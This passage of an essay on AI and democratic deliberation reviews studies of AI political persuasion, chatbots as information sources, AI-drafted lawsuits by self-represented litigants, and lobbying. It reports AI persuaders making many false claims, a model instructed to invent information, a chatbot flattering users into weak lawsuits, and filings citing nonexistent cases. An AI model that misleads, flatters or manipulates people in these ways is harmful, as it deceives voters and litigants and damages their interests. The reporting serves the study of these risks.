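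Lin and colleagues ran election experiments in three countries, including the United States and Poland, in which an AI argued for one of the candidates. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that brief exchanges shifted voters' preferences. According to Nature Asia (2025), arguments about policy persuaded people more than arguments about a candidate's personality. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign. They had also agreed to listen, unlike voters who get an unexpected text message.

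### What a richer campaign can buy

A campaign with more money might use a larger model, train it to persuade, write better instructions for it, or buy data about voters. The 2025 experiments measured how much each of these adds to persuasion.

| Change | Extra persuasion per conversation | What the campaign needs |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained with 10 times the computing power | 1.6 points | Access to the largest models |
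| A model trained with 100 times the computing power | 3.2 points | A model beyond any that existed at the time |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version, which was about the same size | 3.5 points | Access to the right commercial model |
| Special training for persuasion, on open-weight models | 2.3 points | Tens of thousands of recorded conversations |
| The same special training, on commercial models | 0.6 points | The same recordings |
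| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 points | A few sentences in the prompt |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.4 points | Data on every voter |

The most effective special training used a *reward model*, a second model that predicts how far each possible reply would move the listener. At every turn, the system drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Hackenburg and colleagues built their reward model from 56,283 conversations, measuring people's opinions before and after each one. A national party or a large company could afford to collect this data, but a tenants' group could not. However, the reward model helped weak models most. It raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025)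 also found that training made small models much more persuasive, in environments built from existing records of people persuading one another. Once someone releases such a model, other groups can use it without repeating the training.

Telling a model to use facts is free and increases its persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power does. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive, so size is a poor guide to choosing a commercial model. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are probably much larger than GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than either.

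Researchers disagree most about whether personal data makes AI more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people in the United States debated a social or political question for about ten minutes with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents also received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation. Participants who debated GPT-4 with this information had 81 per cent higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view than those who debated a person without it. GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than people when it lacked the information, and having the information did not make people more persuasive.

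Most other evidence points to a smaller effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailored nor interactive AI messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The 2025 British experiments tried three ways of using personal data, and none added more than a point. The results may differ partly because Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage, which made choosing the right argument more important than when an AI can present twenty. Their estimate is also imprecise, with a plausible range from 26 to 161 per cent. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* describes a hypothetical campaign in which AI sends personalised appeals and floods thousands of online forums with invented citizens. The experiments suggest that the personalisation would contribute less than the invented citizens.

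In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most effective options and moved opinion by about 16 points per conversation. The better version of GPT-4o moved it by about 12 without special training, so a campaign that paid for every option would gain about a third more from each conversation. The number of conversations could matter more. Suppose, using invented voter numbers, that 100,000 people can vote in the referendum. The developer's campaign gets 20,000 of them to talk to an AI that moves them 16 points, and the tenants get 5,000 to talk to one that moves them 12. Average opinion would shift by 0.2 × 16 = 3.2 points toward the developer and 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 points toward the tenants, so the developer's effect would be more than five times as large. It would still be four times as large if both sides used the same AI, but only a third larger if they kept their different AIs and reached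 the same number of voters.

Money buys reach through advertising, contact lists and staff, although no campaign can easily get thousands of busy people to type about zoning for nine minutes. The opportunity to be heard, which Dworkin emphasised, is therefore at least as important as the quality of the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap AI persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, who can already pay for professional persuaders. They also warn that equal access would not reduce the power of the companies that build the models. These companies decide which positions a model will argue for, so a company whose model would not argue against the tower could tilt the referendum even if everyone had the same account.

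### Persuasion and accuracy

The changes that made AI more persuasive in 2025 also tended to make it less accurate. Fact-checking software, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the models' claims as accurate overall. Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its accuracy from 78 to 62 per cent. With the most persuasive combinations of changes, the AI made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which about 30 per cent were inaccurate.

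The falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. More likely, a model that has to make many claims runs out of good ones and adds false ones. The developer could therefore use an accurate AI and lose little persuasive power, but it has only a weak incentive to do so. In the 2026 experiments, how many of a persuader's claims were false had almost no correlation with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match).

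*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions while a human or AI persuader tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The researchers paid participants for correct answers and human persuaders for persuading them. People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised this to 82 per cent when it argued for the right answers and lowered it to 55 per cent when it argued for the wrong ones. Human persuaders moved people less in both directions, to 78 and 62 per cent. Both kinds of persuader were about as effective when arguing for wrong answers as for right ones.

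However, listeners became more resistant over time. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. People who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one followed its advice less often afterwards. This did not happen with the human persuaders. A second AI, DeepSeek v3, had no significant overall lead over people. In a long referendum campaign, a developer whose chatbot made false claims about relocation might therefore lose its advantage, but only with voters who noticed a false claim.

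The accuracy of the AI may also depend on which side it argues for. In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, the AI made more inaccurate claims when it supported the right-wing candidate. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, warns that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in models' knowledge, even when the models are told to be truthful. If a model was trained on far more text about housing shortages than about displaced tenants, it could give less reliable arguments to a campaign about displacement than to one about shortages, even if both campaigns have the same subscription.

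### When a citizen uses AI to argue

Citizens seldom use chatbots for political argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) analysed 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 per cent of them. People mostly asked for information, drafted text or worked through documents, and only a small minority expressed an opinion. The collections do not represent all users, but the pattern fits the tenant, who wants the relocation plan explained and a leaflet drafted.

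In the closest test of one-sided help, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023), people discussed gun control online in pairs, and in some pairs one person had an AI assistant that suggested less adversarial wording for their messages. Summerfield and colleagues note that users accepted the suggestions about two-thirds of the time. Their partners rated the conversation more highly, and both people became more willing to let opponents express their views. Policy positions did not change. Because the assistant did not suggest stronger arguments, the experiment cannot show whether an advisor designed to persuade would have changed minds.

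The 2026 coaching of the elite debaters came closer to testing advice on how to win. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them, studied which of their earlier conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been chance. A beginner might learn more, but the debaters were limited mainly by how fast they could type, which advice could not change.

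The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting, which a tenant at home can do freely. If she pastes the chatbot's replies into a discussion with a neighbour, she gets much of its persuasive power, but she is only passing on its argument. She could instead ask it for a 200-word post, which on the 2025 estimates has about 70 per cent of the effect of a full conversation. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, across 4,829 participants, that written AI messages changed attitudes even on polarised questions such as an assault weapons ban. As in the earlier writing experiments, a tenant who writes badly probably gains more from this than a homeowner who writes well.

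Her neighbours may also know her well, an advantage that the developer cannot easily buy. The 2026 experiments put strangers together, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same lead over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A neighbour who has lived in the block for twenty years may persuade people better with three sentences than a chatbot does with thirty-seven claims. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it politically biased. Voters may likewise discount a chatbot if they know that the developer runs it.

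None of these studies gave two opponents AI advisors of different quality and measured whom the audience believed. The 2025 and 2026 experiments compared persuaders who spoke to different listeners, with no opponent present. They measured how far a single advocate can move someone, so their results don't show how much of the developer's advantage would remain if the same voter also heard the tenant.

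### Turning experience into an argument

Sharoff recommends AI for citizens who already have something to say and need help only with turning it into an argument. According to *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, he also warns users in his chapter to watch for bias and false information in the AI's output.

The persuasion experiments give this proposal some indirect support. In text conversations with strangers, facts and evidence persuaded people more than storytelling did. The neighbour's story about travelling to his dialysis clinic might therefore persuade more voters if the leaflet also gave the number of patients in the block, the length of the bus journey and the council's own rule on access to health care. A chatbot can find such details quickly. But the same result strengthens Sanders's and Young's objection, because it suggests that voters, like officials, reward the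 approved manner of arguing.

Testing Sharoff's claim would require recruiting the people it concerns, those whom deliberation now leaves out. The experiments mostly used volunteers from online survey panels, who are comfortable reading and writing on a screen. Researchers would also need to ask the speakers whether the final argument still expressed what they meant, since an AI could, for example, make a tenant more persuasive by replacing her complaint with a more common one.

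### When a citizen uses AI to check claims

Chatbots seem to inform people about as well as search engines do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the 2024 general election and found that up to 13 per cent had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In the study's main trial, 1,147 people used either a chatbot or internet search to research true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Both methods strengthened belief in the true statements and weakened belief in the false ones, but people with a chatbot finished in about 18 minutes instead of 20. Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* reports similar results from two US experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more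 than people with no help, but not substantially more than people who used Google.

In a further British trial, the researchers secretly instructed GPT-4o to persuade its users or to flatter their existing beliefs. Neither instruction changed what people came to believe compared with the ordinary version. This is surprising because the 2025 persuasion experiments, which also used GPT-4o, found large effects. The difference may lie in who led the conversation, though the two sets of experiments also measured different beliefs. People in the British trial were researching a question and asked for what they wanted to know, whereas people in the persuasion experiments faced an AI that was arguing for a position. If so, a voter who directs her own advisor is harder to sway than one targeted by a campaign.

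People who ask a chatbot only for information can still be swayed by it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme*, found that Americans who discussed political issues with a chatbot to learn about them became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share the chatbot's preferences. The effect was no smaller among people who followed the news, cared about politics or knew chatbots well. This is evidence against the idea that educated users can easily see past a chatbot's slant, so the homeowner may be as easily influenced as the tenant.

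Evidence on who learns most from chatbots is mixed. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people compare political parties, daily chatbot users had 2.4 times the odds of reporting a larger gain in knowledge than people who rarely or never used one. But people with fairly low confidence in their political abilities also reported larger gains than the most confident. Both results are self-reported, which can mislead. In *The News with ChatGPT*, an experiment on AI and Google news search with 921 people in the United States and India, those who used GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, and the effects differed between men and women. Jaidka and Furniturewala, in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News*, conclude from a similar comparison that chatbot search can widen gender gaps in political knowledge.

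What people learn from a chatbot also depends on their own attitudes and questions. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) attributes political learning more to users' engagement and sense of political efficacy (their belief that they can understand and influence politics) than to the chatbot's explanations. A resident who expects nobody to listen may therefore learn less from the same answers. Leung and Urminsky (2025) show in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* that people tend to type narrow queries that fit their existing beliefs, and that search engines and chatbots then return answers that reinforce those beliefs. For example, a tenant who asks why towers ruin neighbourhoods will get arguments against towers.

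Leung and Urminsky found that making the tool give broader answers worked better than trying to change how people searched. A chatbot that answered the tenant's question and added the best evidence on the other side would help people who have never learned to ask for it. Prior knowledge offers a little protection. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among less informed listeners and 5.4 among better informed ones. A chatbot that checked each claim as it arrived might protect the tenant's neighbours more, but none of these experiments let listeners consult one while a campaign's AI was arguing with them.

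## Legal argument and self-represented litigants

Suppose the tower's opponents lose the referendum, and the tenant's landlord goes to court to evict her. She now has to persuade a judge instead of councillors or voters. Courts are part of public deliberation because people there give reasons when they dispute rights and rules, and judges normally explain their decisions. Their rulings also affect arguments outside court. If a council skips a legally required hearing, as Kingsland's did, residents can ask a court to order one. The bargains Krier imagines between developers and neighbours start from rights that courts interpret.

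Unlike a councillor, who can leave a letter unread, a court has to deal with every lawsuit that meets its rules, and a defendant who ignores one risks losing by default. By helping an ordinary person sue, an AI advisor could therefore give them influence that does not depend on anyone choosing to listen. The rules are strict, though, and in most American civil cases people who cannot pay for a lawyer have no right to a free one. Many go to court without a lawyer, as *self-represented litigants* ("pro se" in American usage).

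### The representation gap

The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that the stronger side's advantage goes well beyond hiring a better lawyer. He distinguished *one-shotters*, who rarely go to court, from *repeat players*, who have many similar cases. When a tenant has a dispute with a landlord who owns 2,000 flats, the tenant is the one-shotter and the landlord is the repeat player. The landlord wrote the lease with future disputes in mind, its lawyers know the local rules and clerks, and it can spread the cost of a good argument over many cases. It can also choose which disputes reach a judge. If ten tenants challenge the same clause, the landlord can settle with the nine who have strong cases and fight the tenth, so that the only ruling on the clause favours landlords.

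An AI advisor can remove part of this advantage by explaining the lease and the court's rules, but it cannot give the tenant a working relationship with the clerks. It may not help with the landlord's choice of cases either, because an advisor that serves each tenant well will tell the nine to take the money. The tenants would need an association, or advisors that pool information, to notice the pattern and insist on a ruling.

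The Legal Services Corporation, which distributes federal money for legal aid in the United States, estimated in its 2022 *Justice Gap* report that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of the civil legal problems that substantially affected them.

People with lawyers often have stronger cases to begin with, so it is harder to establish how much a lawyer would have helped. To avoid this problem, James Greiner, Cassandra Wolos Pattanayak and Jonathan Hennessy ran two randomised trials in Massachusetts eviction cases. In both, tenants could get limited help, such as assistance with court forms or a lawyer on the day of the hearing, and legal aid lawyers offered a randomly chosen group full representation. In a district court, about two-thirds of tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. In a specialised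 housing court, the researchers found no significant difference. They could not isolate the reason, but the two courts worked differently, and the legal aid offices chose clients and fought cases in different ways.

The limited help in these trials, an explanation of the process and a competently prepared form, was similar to what a chatbot now offers. In the district court, tenants with only that kind of help lost their homes twice as often as tenants whom lawyers offered to represent. In the housing court, limited help seems to have worked about as well as a lawyer. The value of an AI advisor may therefore depend as much on the court as on the AI, and the same chatbot may be more useful in a court that is used to unrepresented people.

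### More people without lawyers

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. For nearly two decades, about 11 per cent of new cases had a self-represented party. The share reached 14.5 per cent in the year to September 2024 and 16.8 per cent in the year to September 2025. Nearly all the growth came from self-represented plaintiffs. Cases with a self-represented plaintiff and a represented defendant rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides did not fall, so most of the new self-represented litigants do not seem to have replaced a lawyer with a chatbot.

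Self-representation grew almost entirely in what Shah and Levy call simple cases. They sorted 86 categories of lawsuit by how common self-representation was before AI. The self-represented share rose sharply in the 48 categories where self-representation was already common, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and barely changed in the 38 where it was rare, such as patents and product liability. A civil rights complaint mainly has to set out the facts in order, and the federal courts publish templates for it, whereas a patent case takes years of expert evidence.

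Self-represented plaintiffs brought 26 per cent of civil rights cases before AI and 38 per cent in 2025, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026), but their share of social security appeals fell from 6.4 to 4 per cent. The law caps fees in those appeals and representatives handle most of the claims, so people could already find affordable help and did not turn to AI instead.

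The federal court in Vermont is the clearest example of AI helping people with a real grievance get into court. It received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in the year to September 2024. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants who asked a judge to order the federal immigration agency to decide their applications, some of which had been pending for two years or more. Online communities shared instructions, including a guide reproduced by Shah and Levy in which an applicant who knew "nothing about law" had Microsoft's free Copilot draft the request and then paid a lawyer $150 to check it. This method suits the claim well because the applicant mainly has to show what she applied for and how long she has waited.

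Individual cases also now generate more docket entries, which record every filing, order and scheduling event. By the spring of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 per cent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Part of this increase comes from the extra cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. When both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose from 18.2 to 22.5. Courts have not become slower so far. However, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings* (Mach, 2026) reports on the ruling of a Canadian appeal judge who has warned that courts have limited capacity to read AI filings.

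To check that people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The sample over-represents lawyers' complaints, so it does not show what share of self-represented litigants use AI. State courts, which hear over 90 per cent of American cases, may receive even more AI writing. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, that people filed in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties in 2026.

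### Did AI cause the rise?

Jason Tashea, who directs technology and data work at the National Center for State Courts, thinks Shah and Levy claim too much. In Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, he accepts that people use AI to write court filings, but argues that other factors could have led them to go to court. Shah and Levy themselves do not claim to estimate a causal effect, because everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, leaving no comparison group.

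One of those forces is economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and Tashea notes that people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. He adds that self-represented filings rose by 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT. Estimates of that earlier rise vary. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites court administrators' figures showing an increase of nearly 13 per cent from 2007 to 2013. Zhang and colleagues found that the self-represented share in 89 of the 94 federal districts stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent from 2005 to 2022, a period that includes the Great Recession.

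Financial hardship is also a poor explanation for who is filing. If people were in court because creditors had sued them, the number of self-represented defendants should have risen, but it fell. Hardship may explain some of the new plaintiffs, since indebted people sometimes sue lenders and credit bureaus. In 2025, household spending on legal services was 12 per cent above its earlier trend, which is evidence against a general decline in paying for lawyers, though the average could hide a decline among poorer people.

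Tashea also suggests that people have had to bring cases that the federal government used to bring for them. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70 per cent of its lawyers. This cannot explain the first part of the rise, because the self-represented share had already gone from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent by September 2024, four months before the new administration took office. It could explain some of the later rise, especially in civil rights cases.

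Zhang and colleagues, who work for an AI company, tried to isolate the effect of chatbots by comparing other litigants with prisoners in the same district. Prisoners have much less access to chatbots, and about 90 per cent of them represented themselves throughout the period. Relative to prisoners, the self-represented share of other litigants rose 1.5 percentage points from 2022 to 2024 and 6.6 points from 2022 to 2025, or 5.7 points after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The comparison accounts for anything that affected all litigants in a district, such as a change in how clerks record cases, but not for household debt or weaker consumer protection, which affect free people more than prisoners.

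Their most useful evidence may be that filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, where lawyers are not allowed to appear and the claim is a one-page form, so a chatbot saves little work. Hardship should have increased filings there too, whereas an AI that makes drafting easier would have little effect.

Tashea is also sceptical of AI detectors. The study supporting the one Shah and Levy used did not test it on legal documents, and other research has found that detectors wrongly flag writing by people who are not native speakers of English. The concern about legal documents can be dismissed, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot to write one. The concern about non-native speakers is harder to dismiss, because the archive contains relatively few documents from people without lawyers. Tashea adds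 that detectors often miss lightly reworded AI text, which would make the true figure higher than 18 per cent.

Together, the timing, the types of case and the text of the complaints make AI a likely cause of much of the increase, but nobody has measured how much it contributed. Tashea told Law360 Pulse that the important question is whether AI produces lawsuits that would otherwise never have reached a court. Researchers could help answer this by asking new litigants how they decided to sue and what help they had.

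### More cases, the same odds

Shah and Levy classified self-represented cases that ended within 180 days by their outcome.

| Outcome | Before AI | Since late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| Parties settled | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost a judgment | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won a judgment | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Tashea sees possible progress in the fall in losses and the rise in settlements, but when a judge dismisses a case, the plaintiff usually gets nothing either. The combined share of dismissals and losses fell from 79 to 76 per cent, so the improvement is about three percentage points, all in settlements.

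More self-represented plaintiffs can win even if each one's chance of winning stays the same. Suppose that exactly 1 per cent of them win. When 19,700 people a year sued, 197 would have won, and now that 39,200 sue, 392 would win. That is 195 more people a year with a judgment in their favour. People who would have sued anyway are no better off, but those who would otherwise not have sued now have a 1 per cent chance of winning instead of none. On a threshold standard this is progress, because more people can bring a grievance to an institution that must answer it. On a gap standard very little has changed, since a landlord who faces one of these litigants in court is as likely to win as before.

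The average win rate can also stay steady because two changes cancel out. If AI raised the original 19,700 litigants' chance of winning from 1 to 1.5 per cent, while the 19,500 newcomers had weaker cases and won 0.5 per cent of the time, about 295 of the first group and 98 of the second would win. That is again almost exactly 1 per cent of the total. AI could therefore be helping litigants even though outcomes are stable, as long as it also draws in weaker cases.

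In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson looked for differences between complaints that seemed to be AI-written and others from the same period. He scored 12,842 self-represented complaints in civil rights and similar cases on three features that research associates with AI prose, namely even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that did not use a court template, the share above his threshold for apparent AI writing was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before.

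The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the others. Yet among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the flagged ones and 53.6 per cent of the rest. Almost half the flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4 per cent of the flagged cases that reached a clear judgment and 8.4 per cent of the unflagged ones, but the first figure represents three wins in 47 cases, too few to judge whether AI lowers the chance of winning. These win rates are higher than Shah and Levy's because they leave out settlements and dismissals.

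Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations, but his data cannot distinguish between them. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and a chatbot produces citations more easily than it draws out the specific facts that matter. Easier drafting may also encourage people to sue over weaker claims. Before AI, the work of writing a complaint deterred some of these people, and a lawyer might have told others that they had no case. A chatbot that flatters its users may tell them that they do. Egorov and Sonin's model suggests that people about to sue without a lawyer would be especially exposed to such flattery, since most know little law and badly want a particular answer.

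The comparison identifies AI users by whether their complaints look AI-written. Someone who used a chatbot to understand the law and then wrote her own account, or who carefully edited the draft, would probably not be flagged, so the flagged group may contain the most careless users. The result is therefore evidence against filing a chatbot's draft unedited, but weaker evidence about AI advice in general.

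The poorest litigants do not seem to be the main beneficiaries. Plaintiffs with very low incomes can ask the court to waive its $405 filing fee, and the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release. The flagged complaints came disproportionately from people who had not previously appeared in Cohen-Sasson's sample, so serial litigants do not explain the increase. Nan Zhong, whom Law360 Pulse interviewed, had no legal training and speaks English as a second language, but he is a software engineering manager at Google. After he approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations and none took his case, he used AI to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He has partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

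Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose. This is close to Bohman's concern that officials should not take silence for consent, because a dismissed complaint at least puts a grievance on the record. A litigant may disagree if she spent months on a case that a candid advisor would have told her to drop. James Tyminski, a defence lawyer, told Law360 Pulse about an opponent who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then ended her case, though he believes she would have recovered something with a lawyer.

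### The other side's tools

Repeat players also have AI, and they have lawyers to check its work. Some are spending heavily on it. Kirkland, for example, plans a $500 million platform. But the richest firms have not always integrated AI the most. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 large American firms' finances with a survey of how well they had integrated AI. Firms in the top tier for AI earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom tier. Clients may forbid AI on their most sensitive matters, and firms that compete on price have more reason to cut costs. Tenants are more likely to face firms that compete on price, since landlords rarely hire the most expensive lawyers for an eviction.

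At the moment, AI may raise costs for defendants more than it saves them. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) quotes Kristin White, a lawyer for employers, who estimates that claims by self-represented litigants cost 10 to 15 per cent more to defend against than typical claims. These litigants file more motions and ask for larger settlements. Another defence lawyer said her opponents replied to filings within an hour. Both lawyers have an interest in making the problem sound serious, but the rise in docket entries supports their accounts.

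Higher defence costs give litigants bargaining power unrelated to their reasons. If a case normally costs $80,000 to defend, an extra 10 to 15 per cent is $8,000 to $12,000, and an employer who cares only about money would pay up to that much more to settle, whatever the merits. This might explain some of the additional settlements in Shah and Levy's data. Equality advocates may still welcome them, because large firms have long worn down poorer opponents with paperwork. In Eriksen's terms, though, both sides would be bargaining with force in the background, and more AI would add to that force without improving the arguments.

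AI helps repeat players most when the other side never responds. Tashea describes debt collection as the fastest-growing type of case in American courts, and says a handful of companies file most of the predatory lawsuits, expecting to win by default. He cites evidence from state courts that corporate filers use AI. A company that already holds a debtor's name, balance and address can produce ten thousand complaints almost as easily as ten. Each defendant has to notice the papers, understand them and reply before a deadline. A free chatbot could write a good reply in minutes, but only if the defendant opens the papers and thinks to ask.

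Courts can protect people who don't respond to a lawsuit by checking that the company suing them has proved its claim before granting a default judgment. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) reports that American courts review millions of these judgments a year and that overworked staff make mistakes. The assistant it describes checks each case against the legal requirements and cites the documents it relies on. In an experiment with 66 law students, the assistant cut errors by up to 62 per cent and time by up to 34 per cent on requirements that involved searching many documents. This kind of check protects debtors who take no action themselves, which a personal advisor can't do.

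Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people who work in public defence, which represents people accused of crimes who cannot afford a lawyer. The interviewees thought AI was most promising for reviewing large volumes of digital evidence, but cost, restrictive office rules, confidentiality risks and poor tools held them back. If prosecutors and large firms adopt such tools first, people with a free lawyer could fall behind even as people with no lawyer gain access to chatbots.

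### How good the legal help is

Chatbots now answer well-posed legal questions better than many experts. According to ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, professors from 14 American law schools wrote 40 questions typical of first-year contracts students, then answered them alongside two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM. In nearly 3,000 blind comparisons, the professors preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's 75 per cent of the time. Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that they also flagged the AI's answers as potentially misleading or harmful far less often.

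This is good news for a tenant who asks what a clause in her lease means, but the professors knew which questions to ask and included the facts needed to answer them. The tenant may not know that the date on her eviction notice matters, or that a broken boiler could be a defence. An AI advisor that only answers what she types would not ask about either, as a lawyer would.

Whole cases are also harder than single questions. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal-AI company Harvey, tests AI systems on complete pieces of legal work. The share that the best system got fully right rose from about 7 per cent in May 2026 to 25 per cent in October. Zhang and colleagues cite a separate evaluation in which a system met about 83 per cent of the individual requirements. Both results can be true because small failures add up. If a document has to satisfy ten requirements and an AI meets each one 90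 per cent of the time, independently, it gets all ten right only 35 per cent of the time. A lawyer can find and fix the errors, but a self-represented litigant files the document with the errors in it. If these systems keep improving at the 2026 rate, there will soon be fewer errors for lawyers to catch.

Self-represented litigants bear the consequences of AI's mistakes. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that New York's rules hold everyone who signs a court document responsible for it, with or without a lawyer, but it found no research on whether self-represented people can judge the quality of AI legal writing. Strom reports that a database of misused AI in court recorded 52 rulings in February 2026, compared with two a year earlier, and that American judges had fined at least 24 self-represented litigants since mid-2023. One owed more than $66,000 after he repeatedly cited cases that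 did not exist. New York legislators have considered a ban on AI tools that give legal advice. A ban would protect people from bad advice, but it would also take away the only legal advice many of them have, while law firms could keep using their own systems.

Nobody seems to have published a trial that randomly gave people without lawyers an AI advisor and followed their cases to the end. Researchers could model one on the Massachusetts eviction trials, randomly giving tenants court forms alone, the forms with a chatbot, or the forms with a lawyer, and recording who kept their homes. Eviction is a practical place to start because lawyers can make a large difference there, and large effects can be detected with fewer people. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a rise from one-third to two-thirds of tenants keeping their homes takes about 30 people in each group, while detecting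 a doubling of a 1 per cent win rate in federal court would take about 2,300. Some landlords would also have AI and some would not, so researchers could use a large enough trial to test whether tenants still gain when both sides have it.

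## Lobbying and policy analysis

Judges in eviction cases apply statutes, so people who want different rules have to go to a legislature. Suppose a state representative who sympathises with the tenant plans a bill requiring developers to rehouse the people they displace within a mile of their old homes. To prepare it, someone has to find out how similar laws work elsewhere, estimate the cost, write the text and work out how many legislators would vote for it. Her two policy staff also cover schools, roads and hospitals. The developers' trade association employs lobbyists who do this work all year for legislators on its side, while the tenants' federation has a part-time organiser who uses a chatbot.

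### Lobbying as help for allies

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue that the evidence does not fit well with the common views of lobbying as buying votes or changing minds. One estimate they discuss implied that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill with only $180 in extra campaign contributions, which is too little to look like payment for a vote. Lobbyists also spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which would make little sense if they were trying to change minds.

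Hall and Deardorff treat lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator has to work to influence policy, but she cares about many issues and has little staff time. A lobbyist for an interest group specialises in one issue and helps legislators who share the group's goal. The help includes policy analysis, labour such as drafting and speechwriting, and political intelligence about who will oppose a bill, how the votes stand and which procedure might work. It lets the legislator do more to advance her views but does not change them.

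An example with invented numbers shows why lobbyists choose their allies carefully. A representative's staff have 100 hours a month and spend 20 of them on housing. If a lobbyist does 20 hours of the staff's work with no conditions, the office has 120 hours. It will probably keep to its usual proportions, so housing gets 24 hours and the lobbyist has gained only 4. Another representative, whose office spends 60 per cent of its time on housing, would put 12 of the 20 extra hours into it, so the lobbyist would gain more by helping her.

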